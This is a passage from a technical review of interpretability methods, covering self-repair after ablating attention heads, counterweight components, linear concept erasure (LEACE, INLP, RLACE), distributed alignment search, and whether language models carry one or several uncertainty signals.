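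The repair was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes compensated for almost none of its contribution and sometimes for more than all of it, in which case the model did better without the head. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda argue that this matters less for finding important heads than for measuring their importance. A few heads are so much more important than the rest that they stand out even if ablation captures only part of their effect.

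Some of the repair did not come from other heads or MLPs at all. Before a model calculates its logits, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the final vector by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains becomes larger. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

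(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

Suppose a token has a logit of 12, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so a 2% change in scale makes up for almost half of the loss. In many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure, since they counted only the tokens on which a head mattered most and capped the share for each token at 100%. Deleting a direction also shortens the vector there, so the same rescaling can weaken the ablation's effect.

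Another part of the repair came from single neurons in the MLPs. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in more than 40% of cases a single one made up for at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect. The neuron varied. In the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

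### Learned backup or side effect of ablation

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but became more cautious after the normalisation result. Ablation may produce combinations of activations that no text could produce. The model was not trained on them, so a response that looks like repair may be an accident. McGrath and colleagues point out that a backup that works only after ablation seems to waste parameters, since nobody removes heads from a model in use. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components and that models which tolerate this learn better, but they offer no evidence.

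*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the arithmetic of attention can also produce compensation. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into weights that add up to 1 and determine how much the head attends to each token. If two tokens carry the same information and each has a weight of one half, removing one token's score gives the other a weight of 1, and the head's output stays the same. Removing both scores does change the output. This compensation doesn't require any part of the network to detect the removal.

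The backup heads in GPT-2 small respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any large disturbance. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked the other heads by how much their importance increased. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The team then searched 5,000 random trios of heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt task performance and shifted the output. When they removed the 16 closest matches instead, the figure fell to 40%, with a spread of 13 points.

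*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model. It compares removing a block of the network with adding disturbances of the same size at the same place that are unrelated to what the block computes. Compensation depended on the content of the block, not on the size of the disturbance.

These results show that the response is specific, but it could still be a by-product. Rushing and Nanda discuss one way this could happen, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which many components refine. Something in the stream indicates that a name needs copying, the first suitable head copies it, and that head's output indicates that the name has been copied. If that head is missing, the first signal is still active when the stream reaches the next suitable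 head, which then copies the name. The backup heads would then be ordinary heads that happen to do little in these sentences when the earlier head is present.

Some evidence supports this. On more varied text, the backup name movers copy names without any ablation. They also do so on the original task when given the residual stream that the name movers received. Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect shrinks when they add its own output to its input, as one would expect if the output marked a task as finished. However, they report anecdotally that models do not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that track the previous token or continue a repeated sequence. Some tasks also require several heads to work in a fixed order, which leaves less room for a later head to take over.

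Models can also recover from damage to the text they read. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers only on clean number sequences, then deleted or replaced some of the numbers in new sequences. The models often still predicted the right next number. Removing four, six or all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to its usual level, on average across layers. Garg and Beck consider this separate from self-repair, but it shows that a network can tolerate missing information without being trained to, which weakens the argument that a backup would have to be a deliberate safeguard.

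Removing the name movers understates their role if another head takes over the copying, whether training favoured that backup or produced it by accident. When interpreting an ablation, it matters much more whether the second component supports the answer at all than why it exists.

### Backups and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like self-repair is usually the release of an opposing force that was already present. The paper calls a component that exerts such a force a counterweight. The copy-suppressing heads and the erasing neurons are examples.

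In this example, a component adds a to the output, where a is 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is removed. The partial backup from the toy model adds 0.7 × (1 − a). A counterweight adds −0.7 × a, which cancels most of the component's contribution. The table shows the output in each case.

| Second component | Intact model | a removed | Second component removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
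| Backup: 0.7 × (1 − a) | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterweight: −0.7 × a | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing *a* lowers the output by 0.3 in both rows, while *a*'s direct effect is 1, so the measured self-repair is 0.7 in both. With the backup, *a* provides the entire output, so ablation understates its role. With the counterweight, *a*'s net contribution is only 0.3, which ablation measures correctly and the direct effect exaggerates.

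The interaction defined for pairs of removals does not distinguish a backup from a counterweight either. It is 1 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.7 for the backup and 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7 for the counterweight, whose own removal raises the output by 0.7. Removing a first and then the second component does distinguish them, because the second removal lowers the output from 0.7 to 0 if the component is a backup and changes nothing if it is a counterweight.

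Ahmad and colleagues looked for counterweights among single neurons and directions, in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and the statements came in pairs that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 lies halfway between the values for the true and the false statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. The contributions approximately followed a straight line,

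contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution that remains at a dose of 0 and γ is the strength of the response to the core.

Of the 81 later neurons and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the core signal weakened. A line fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at one half and minus one half fairly well. If a component had switched on only after the core failed, its contribution should have stayed flat at first and then risen. Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same linear relationship, all with a negative slope. They conclude that the reported backup is a coupling already active in the intact model.

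The straight line does not fully support that conclusion, because it rules out a sudden switch but not a gradual takeover. A component with own = 0.7 and γ = −0.7 contributes 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 at the normal dose and 0.7 once the signal is gone. It obeys the law, and it is also the backup in the first row of the table. Gong and colleagues' ranking is more informative here. It places heads higher if removing them matters more once the name movers are gone, whereas removing a counterweight matters less at that point. The eight backup name movers rank high, so they seem to be backups in the sense that matters for ablation, while the two copy-suppressing heads are counterweights, which would mean that GPT-2 small contains both.

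In the true-or-false experiment, the normalisation step explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because they removed whole heads and measured a different quantity. Replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shorten the final vector.

Components often seem to oppose each other in current models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors would have a similarity close to 0. The pattern is absent early in training and develops gradually. When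 the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often added a vector in the direction of the missing output, most clearly in the early layers. They warn that such extreme changes put the model in states it never enters in normal use. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup name movers.

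A counterweight could explain why steering has a strong effect and ablation a weak one, if the counterweight has a limit. One that responds in proportion weakens both equally. In the second row of the table, adding 1 to a raises the output by 0.3, and removing 1 lowers it by 0.3. But Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition begins to weaken once a layer's output exceeds about twice its normal size, and Ahmad and colleagues also saw the response level off at extreme doses. A large steering vector could therefore overwhelm the opposition and have almost its full effect, while deleting the modest natural signal would change little, even without a second copy of the signal. An experimenter can check for this by steering with amounts no larger than the signal's natural range.

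### Beyond names and facts

Researchers do not always find backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits that represent whether something is alive. After removing the circuit from each of four models, the researchers repeated the search and found almost nothing that could replace it. They conclude that there was no strong, compact backup circuit. The search looked for small circuits, so it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair in models that make predictions from tables of data, but in one of them, TabPFN 2.5, removing an early layer usually caused damage that later layers did not repair.

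In the true-or-false experiment, three of the four models had two core neurons. Disturbing both changed the later components more than disturbing either one, and when the disturbances were small, the joint change was larger than the sum of the two separate changes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carried when only one was disturbed. This is the closest these experiments come to showing two active carriers of one judgement, but the judgement was about whether a statement is true. The experiment did not isolate how sure the model was, which is a different variable.

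No published study appears to have shown an active backup for an uncertainty signal. Most of the methods described here could not detect one without changes, because they measure repair through the logit of a particular word. An uncertainty direction in the middle of a network may have almost no direct effect on any word but still influence whether the model abstains, because later layers use it. Its direct effect would be close to zero before and after an ablation, so the gap between direct and total effect would not measure repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues listed whether a Hydra effect could occur for features, rather than logits, as an open question. To demonstrate one for uncertainty, a researcher would have to delete the signal, find a component that starts carrying the same information in response, and show that also removing this component changes the model's decisions.

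In the nearest existing result, McDougall and colleagues found that the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small makes the model's predictions less concentrated and reduces its overconfidence. When they ablated this head, the other suppressing head, one layer later, often did part of the suppression instead, because the first head was no longer doing it. So at least one component that lowers a model's confidence has a partial backup. But the head acts on the logits of particular words already in the text, and nobody has shown that it represents how likely the model is to be wrong.

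## How can one count the directions that carry a concept?

Deleting one direction can understate a signal's role if the same activations also carry the signal along other directions, so it would help to know how many there are. Researchers can count them at a single layer and token in several ways, but the results can differ a hundredfold for the same concept in the same model. Some methods count the directions researchers must delete before a probe fails. Others count how many probes they can train in succession, or how many dimensions they must swap to change an output. All of these methods miss copies of the signal at other layers or tokens, and finding those copies requires removing the signal from several places at once.

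### When a linear probe has nothing to read

A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and is trained to minimise its loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The result covers all convex losses, for which the loss of an average output is never higher than the average of the outputs' losses. Logistic regression uses a convex loss.

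The probe is linear, so its average output for a class equals its output at the class mean. The loss is convex, so replacing every output in a class with that average cannot raise the loss. If all the class means are equal, this replacement gives every example the same output, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. If two means differ, a logistic regression can improve on the best constant guess by putting a small weight on the difference between them.

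With two classes, the difference between the means is a single vector, so deleting its direction makes the means equal. In the toy model that introduced directional ablation, deleting v = (0.6, 0.8) turns the averages for sure and unsure questions into (7, 1) − 5v = (4, −3) and (13, 9) − 15v = (4, −3). Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, called this mean projection and found that one projection was enough to stop linear classifiers from separating the classes. Mean projection uses the same arithmetic as ablating a difference-in-means direction.

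The guarantee is about loss, and some other measures of a probe's success can stay above chance. A common one is AUC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can be informative by this measure even if the class means are equal. For example, a score could be 0 on every sure question, and on unsure questions be 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but an unsure question scores higher than a sure one 75% of the time, so the AUC is 0.75.

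### Continuous quantities and several quantities at once

Entropy and stated confidence are numbers and not classes, but one direction is enough for a number too. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, show which direction to delete. For a quantity y and activations h, it is the covariance

c = average of (y − mean of y) × (h − mean of h).

Once the component along c is removed, no linear regression predicts y better than always predicting the mean of y. If y has only two values, c is parallel to the difference in means, so the two results agree.

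Each quantity has one covariance vector, so erasing several quantities requires deleting as many directions as there are linearly independent vectors among them. This number is the rank of the covariance matrix. Entropy, the probability of the top answer and stated confidence would together need at most three directions, or only one if their covariance vectors were parallel. Likewise, if a concept has three classes, such as sure, unsure and in between, the class means differ along at most two directions, or only one if they lie on a straight line. *LEACE* erased 18 parts of speech by deleting 17 directions.

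The number of directions needed for erasure therefore depends on how the researcher labels the concept. If the label is a single number, erasure needs at most one direction, however many parts of the network compute or use that number, so finding that one direction erases uncertainty is not evidence against redundancy. Erasure is also guaranteed only against linear probes. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and may recover part of the signal, as in the earlier example with two readings in one vector.

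### Deleting one classifier after another

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), gives much larger counts. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from all the activations, and repeats both steps on the result until no new classifier does better than always choosing the most common class.

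They tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed vectors for individual words, using words whose vectors are associated with men or women. A linear classifier at first told the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Because this took so many rounds, they concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions at right angles to each other.

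The 2022 paper by Ravfogel and colleagues overturned that conclusion with a method called RLACE, which trains a linear predictor of the concept against an adversary that selects k directions to delete so that the prediction is as bad as possible. On GloVe, deleting one direction brought accuracy down to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20.

The gap was wider for BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. The researchers gave BERT short biographies and tried to remove each person's gender from its activations. A classifier predicted gender from the activations with 99.3% accuracy before the edit, 52.5% after RLACE deleted one direction, and 99.0% after INLP deleted one. INLP needed about 100 rounds to reduce that accuracy to chance. By then, a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%, whereas RLACE left it at 78.9%.

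A small example shows why INLP needs extra rounds. Suppose the averages for sure and unsure questions differ by 2 in each of two coordinates, so the gap between the means is (2, 2). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently along a bell curve, with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The best linear classifier gives less weight to the noisier coordinate. It divides each gap by the variance, which gives the weights w = (2/1, 2/4) = (2, 0.5). Deleting this direction changes the gap to

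(2, 2) − (5/4.25) × (2, 0.5) ≈ (−0.35, 1.41),

where 5 is the dot product of the gap with w and 4.25 is the squared length of w. The new gap has a length of 1.46, compared with 2.83 before, so 51% of it remains. If the two classes are equally common, the first classifier is right 87% of the time and a second one, trained after the deletion, is right 65% of the time. INLP therefore deletes two directions. Deleting the direction of the gap itself, (1, 1)/√2, would have made the two classes indistinguishable at once.

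LEACE, the erasure method that gave its paper its name, combines the two vectors. With d for the gap and μ for the overall mean, its formula for two classes becomes

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·d] d.

The method in *LEACE* measures where an activation lies between the classes along the classifier's direction, then subtracts the matching multiple of the gap between the class means. The paper proves that this is the smallest edit, on average, that makes the means equal. In the example, if both methods preserve the overall mean, the average squared change is 3.6 for LEACE and 4.5 for mean projection.

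### The count depends on the coordinates

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of erasure rounds can change even when the information in the activations does not. Let S and N be independent random numbers, and let the label depend only on whether S is positive. If the activations are (S, N), one round of a least-squares version of INLP removes everything about the label. If the coordinates are mixed so that the activations are (S + N, N), no information is lost, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives S. The best probe does this subtraction, so its weights are (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves a multiple of S + 2N, which still correlates with the label, so a second probe can detect the label. Deleting only the first coordinate would have left N, which is independent of the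 label.

The table gives five quantities that researchers might call the dimension of the concept in this example.

| Quantity | Activations (S, N) | Activations (S + N, N) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Dimensions that keep everything relevant to the label | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the covariance with the label | 1 | 1 |
| Fewest directions to delete to remove the label | 1 | 1 |
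| Rounds of INLP | 1 | 2 |

The discrepancy can be much larger. In a similar construction with a two-dimensional concept in an eight-dimensional space, rotating the coordinates left the count at two. Stretching them unevenly raised it to eight in all 50 trials at each strength of stretching tested. When Jin and colleagues measured angles relative to the covariance of the data, the count was two every time. They claim only that a count has no meaning until one has chosen how to measure angles, not that covariance is the right choice for every purpose.

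They also warn against testing an erasure on the data used to fit it. If a researcher equalises the class means on a sample and trains a logistic regression on the same sample, its weights stay at zero and its AUC is exactly 0.5. This follows from algebra, so it does not show that the concept is gone from new examples.

### From probes to behaviour

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model relies on a property by erasing it from the activations, running the rest of the model, and measuring how its word predictions change. The main finding was that a property can be easy to read with a probe but have little influence on the predictions.

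The original experiments used INLP, which can remove information other than the target concept, so a change in behaviour could come from that loss. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) constructs a case where the first round of INLP deletes a feature needed for the main task and leaves the target concept untouched. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also warns that each further projection distorts the activations in ways that may be unrelated to the target concept.

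*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, intervening on one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the model's 768 dimensions and still left a classifier above chance, while LEACE needed to delete only 17 to bring it down to chance. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. The choice of erasure method therefore changed the conclusion about where BERT relies on parts of speech.

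A cruder eraser can also exaggerate how much a model relies on a concept. When the researchers erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A cruder eraser, which ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. So deleting more directions until the behaviour changes is a poor test for redundancy unless one also checks what else the deletions removed.

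### Swapping a subspace

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for dimensions that control an output instead of dimensions that a probe can read. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it as a way to match a variable in a simple explanation, such as "the model is unsure", with part of a network's activations. The researcher chooses a number of dimensions k and starts with any k directions at right angles to each other. If these are the columns of a matrix R, then

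h_B′ = h_B + RRᵀ(h_A − h_B)

replaces the part of B's activation within these dimensions with the corresponding part of A's. For k = 1 this is the patching along a single direction described earlier.

Suppose the model abstains on question A and answers question B. If the k dimensions carry the uncertainty that determines this choice, the model should abstain on B after the swap and answer A after the reverse swap. Training adjusts R over many pairs to make the outputs follow the swaps as closely as possible. One then repeats the training for several values of k to find the smallest at which the outputs still follow the swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this manual search with Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions together with R.

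The original paper found subspaces that perfectly matched variables for whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". Closer inspection showed that the entailment subspace consisted of smaller parts that represented the identities of the words. So even if a subspace acts as a single variable in one test, further tests may show that it contains several.

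The smallest k can be smaller than the number of redundant copies. Suppose the model that abstains if a + b > 0.5 holds both readings in the same vector, along u₁ and u₂. Swapping only the component along the diagonal (u₁ + u₂)/√2 transfers the whole sum a + b, so the decision always follows the swap and DAS needs only one dimension. The two readings are still redundant, because the model would abstain on a hard question after losing either one.

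### Swaps that work through a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change the output in the expected way without revealing how the model normally produces it. Their example combines two directions. The activation along the first differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the activation along the second can affect the output but is the same for both inputs.

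Let the first coordinate be 4 on an unsure question and 0 on a sure one, and suppose that no later component uses it. Let the second coordinate be 0 on both, and suppose that raising it would make the model abstain. The activations are (4, 0) and (0, 0). If a researcher patches the component along v = (1, 1)/√2 from the unsure question into the sure one, the result is

(0, 0) + (4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2).

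The second coordinate rises from 0 to 2 and the model abstains, which makes it look as if v carries the model's uncertainty. Patching either coordinate alone would do nothing, because the first has no effect and the second already has the same value in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues describe the same effect in another way. In the example, the components along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both differ between the two questions, but their effects on the output cancel, so patching only one removes the cancellation. This resembles a counterweight, except that both opposing parts are in the same vector.

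Makelov and colleagues found an example of this problem in GPT-2 small when it completes a sentence with the right name. DAS found a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although the layer contributed almost nothing to the circuit. MLPs are prone to this problem because their hidden activations have more dimensions than their output, so many directions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less vulnerable, and they also found a direction for the same information whose role they confirmed with further experiments.

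Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Even if they are right, a successful swap shows that k dimensions are enough to control the output, but doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses them. To test this, one must also check whether the part of the subspace that affects the output varies between ordinary inputs.

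Makelov and colleagues note that a failed swap is as ambiguous as a failed ablation, because another copy or a backup may keep the output unchanged.

### The geometry of correctness in eleven models

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied most of these methods to one concept, the correctness of an answer. They studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main test was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They gave each model a question with a ready-made answer, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and compared the recordings for correct and incorrect answers.

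"Confidence" here means the model's internal representation of correctness, which can differ from the confidence measured from its outputs. When Qwen2-7B judged whether answers on TruthfulQA were true, the probabilities it gave had an AUC of 0.48, while a classifier that used its activations reached 0.93. On three other, more ordinary tests, the two methods differed by at most about 3 points. The large gap on TruthfulQA is unsurprising because its questions are meant to elicit confident, wrong answers.

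The four tests of dimension in the paper changed different things and measured different outcomes.

| Test | What the researchers changed | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes limited to a few dimensions | Nothing | AUC of a probe | Highest with 2 to 8 dimensions |
| RLACE erasure | Recorded activations | AUC of a probe | Falls to about 0.5 |
| DAS | Recorded activations | Predictions of a classifier | Best with 1 to 5 dimensions |
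| Steering | Activations while the model wrote answers | Error rate of the answers | Changes by 9.1 points |

To find out how many dimensions a probe needs, Cho and colleagues used partial least squares, which finds the directions that covary most with the label. The probe's AUC rose over the first few dimensions and then fell. In GPT-2 it was 0.72 with one dimension, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. In Qwen2.5-14B it was 0.93 with one, 0.95 with two and 0.94 with 32. They argue that the extra dimensions contain noise, and that fitting this noise wastes the limited training data.

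A peak above one dimension can occur even when the class means differ along only one direction, so it does not show that several directions carry the concept. In the example with a gap of (2, 2), a probe limited to the direction of the gap would have an AUC of 0.90, while a probe with a second dimension could reach 0.94 by giving less weight to the noisier coordinate. The position of the peak also varies with the procedure. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, it was at 5 dimensions in the main analysis and at 12 in a simpler one, although the scores at 8 and 12 were almost the same.

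Cho and colleagues also found that a simple rule works about as well as a trained probe. The rule labels an activation correct or incorrect according to which group's average activation is nearer. Within the reduced subspace, the two methods were within 0.02 AUC of each other in nine models. The classes therefore differ mainly in their means, and deleting one direction removes that kind of difference.

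In five models, RLACE lowered the probe's AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51. In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, it fell from 0.94 to 0.48. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show how many dimensions the concept occupies, since removing one direction is always enough for a concept with two classes. INLP again did worse despite deleting much more, leaving the AUC between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds.

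Cho and colleagues conclude from the erasure that the subspace is necessary for detecting correctness. The experiment shows that their probe depends on the subspace, but not that the model does, because they did not measure the model's answers after the erasure. The probe would fail without the subspace even if the model never used it.

The DAS result has the same limitation. Cho and colleagues base their claim about the number of causal dimensions on this test alone. DAS worked best with 5 dimensions in GPT-2, 1 in GPT-2 Large and 3 in each of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. But they ran DAS on stored activations, without running the language models. They trained it so that swapping dimensions between a correct and an incorrect answer would flip a classifier's prediction, so the result describes how many dimensions the classifier needs. Even for the classifier, the evidence for more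 than one dimension is weak, because going from one dimension to the best number raised the AUC by at most 0.011.

Of these tests, only steering measured what a model wrote. Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction at every token in layer 20 of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 questions not used to find the direction. The largest vectors they added were about a quarter as long as a typical activation. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest steering towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest steering towards "correct", a difference of 9.1 points before rounding. Random directions and directions at right angles to the probe's changed the error rate by less than one point.

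In five other models the effect was between 2.8 and 10.0 points. It was smallest in Gemma-2-2B, where a control direction at right angles changed the error rate by 4.5 points the opposite way, so the controls were not always neutral. The scoring was also rough, since it counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. In a separate test on Qwen2-7B's free-form answers, this kind of scoring agreed poorly with a language model's verdicts.

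The paper reports how steering changed the models' behaviour, but for erasure it reports only the effect on what a probe could read. Its results therefore can't show whether correctness has a strong effect on behaviour when added and a weak one when removed.

The use of supplied answers is another reason for caution. The method separated correct from incorrect supplied answers with an AUC of 0.96, but its AUC was only 0.69 on a multiple-choice test where Qwen2-7B chose the answers itself. The lower figure is more relevant to abstention, because a model deciding whether to abstain has to judge its own answer.

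The comparison between datasets bears more directly on redundancy. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.18 to 0.47, below chance, on HaluEval, another test with correct and incorrect answers. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.99. The directions from the two datasets had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08, so they were almost at right angles, and deleting one would leave the other nearly intact.

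That could mean that the models represent correctness in more than one way, or that each probe learned features specific to its dataset. The second explanation is plausible because HaluEval and TruthfulQA structure their questions and answers differently. Training probes on several datasets at once gave some evidence of a shared signal. In the five instruction-tuned models tested, this raised the average AUC on datasets left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 after training on TruthfulQA alone. The smaller GPT-2 models improved by at most about 5 points.

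Nearly orthogonal probe directions are evidence that several directions carry a concept only if each one also affects the model's behaviour. Researchers have found several independent directions that can influence refusal. For uncertainty, one must also check whether the directions carry the same signal or distinct ones, such as doubt about a fact and doubt about what a question means.

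## Does a model carry one uncertainty signal or several?

Two directions that both track uncertainty may be duplicates or may carry different signals. Duplicates, which are the only case of redundancy in the strict sense, rise and fall together on the same questions, so either one gives the model the same information. If the signals differ, one direction might respond to an unfamiliar name and the other to a vague question. Both may still support the same judgement, such as whether to decline a question, and deleting one then leaves some of the abstentions in place.

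### Correctness probes on 16 datasets

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) argue that language models represent uncertainty in several largely independent ways. They tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on questions from 16 datasets covering trivia, common sense, school science, mathematics and programming. For each model, layer and dataset, they trained a logistic regression to predict from the residual stream whether the model would answer correctly.

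In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer's probe was 58% to 76% accurate, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on one dataset usually scored close to 50% on the others. At layer 22, nearly all the probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles to each other, except for that of a probe trained on all the datasets together.

Mathematics was an exception. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on any of three sets of word problems (GSM8K, ASDiv and SVAMP) also predicted errors on the other two. Across datasets generally, probes transferred better when the model had been trained further to follow instructions or to use a special "I don't know" token. Cohen and colleagues report that such training also makes errors easier to predict, but in their figures the effect varies by model. Averaged over the 16 datasets, accuracy at the best layer rises from 0.69 to 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B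 and changes by less than two points for Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B.

Poor transfer is evidence against duplicate signals. If a direction found on trivia held a copy of the signal found on programming tasks, it would predict errors on those tasks too. The result therefore suggests different signals, each useful for its own kind of question. The mathematics probes are better candidates for duplicates because they predict errors on the same problems, but they could also be imperfect estimates of a single direction. Distinguishing these possibilities would require checking whether the probes agree on individual problems and whether the model's behaviour depends on each probe's direction.

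Cohen and colleagues did not steer or delete any of the directions. Their closest test of behaviour was a separate one that asked models whether they knew the answer. The accuracy of these self-assessments correlated with the accuracy of the probes at 0.38 to 0.45. The study therefore does not establish whether any of the 16 directions affects whether a model abstains.

### What near-orthogonal weights can prove

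Two probes can have nearly orthogonal weights even if they are estimates of the same direction. Suppose that one direction separates right from wrong answers on two datasets, with a gap of 2 between the class averages. Suppose also that each of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream varies at random with a variance of 1. A difference in means computed from n examples per class then has an error with a variance of 2/n in each dimension, so the squared length of the error is about 2 × 4,096/n. With 500 examples per class this is 16.4, while the squared length of the true gap is only 4. The expected cosine similarity between the two estimates is

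4/(4 + 16.4) ≈ 0.20.

Each estimate would classify new answers with about 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for the true direction. If the data were scarce, a single signal would therefore produce both low similarity and mediocre accuracy.

Real activations are less noisy than this in most dimensions. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the difference in means was fairly stable, but a trained classifier's weights were not. Cohen and colleagues give no error bars and argue that statistical errors are very likely negligible across so many models and datasets. But adding datasets does not make any one weight vector more precise.

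Noise alone would not explain the poor transfer. In the example, both estimates work equally well on both datasets, since the underlying direction is the same. But a probe with a shared direction can still transfer poorly because of its threshold, and Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy with the threshold learned on the original dataset. Suppose the component along the shared direction averages 0 on right answers and 2 on wrong ones in one dataset, so that the threshold is 1. If the averages in another dataset are 3 and 5, the probe labels nearly every answer as wrong and scores about 50% on a balanced test. The direction still separates the classes just as well, so AUC, which depends only on the ranking, would not change.

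Trained probes still transferred poorly in an experiment that used AUC, but simpler directions lost much less accuracy in ranking errors. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, fitted error detectors on 256 responses from one benchmark and applied them to three others, in Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small. Logistic regressions had an average AUC of 0.75 to 0.81 on the training benchmark and 0.62 to 0.66 on the others. Difference-in-means directions lost only 0.01 to 0.04, with an AUC of about 0.69 to 0.73 after transfer.

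The transferred signal partly reflects the length of the model's reasoning, since wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. Length alone had an AUC of about 0.68 to 0.70. When Braun and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the AUC for length fell to about 0.52, while the transferred difference in means still had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.67. The difference in means had a higher AUC than the transferred logistic regression in two of the three models and a slightly lower one in Magistral.

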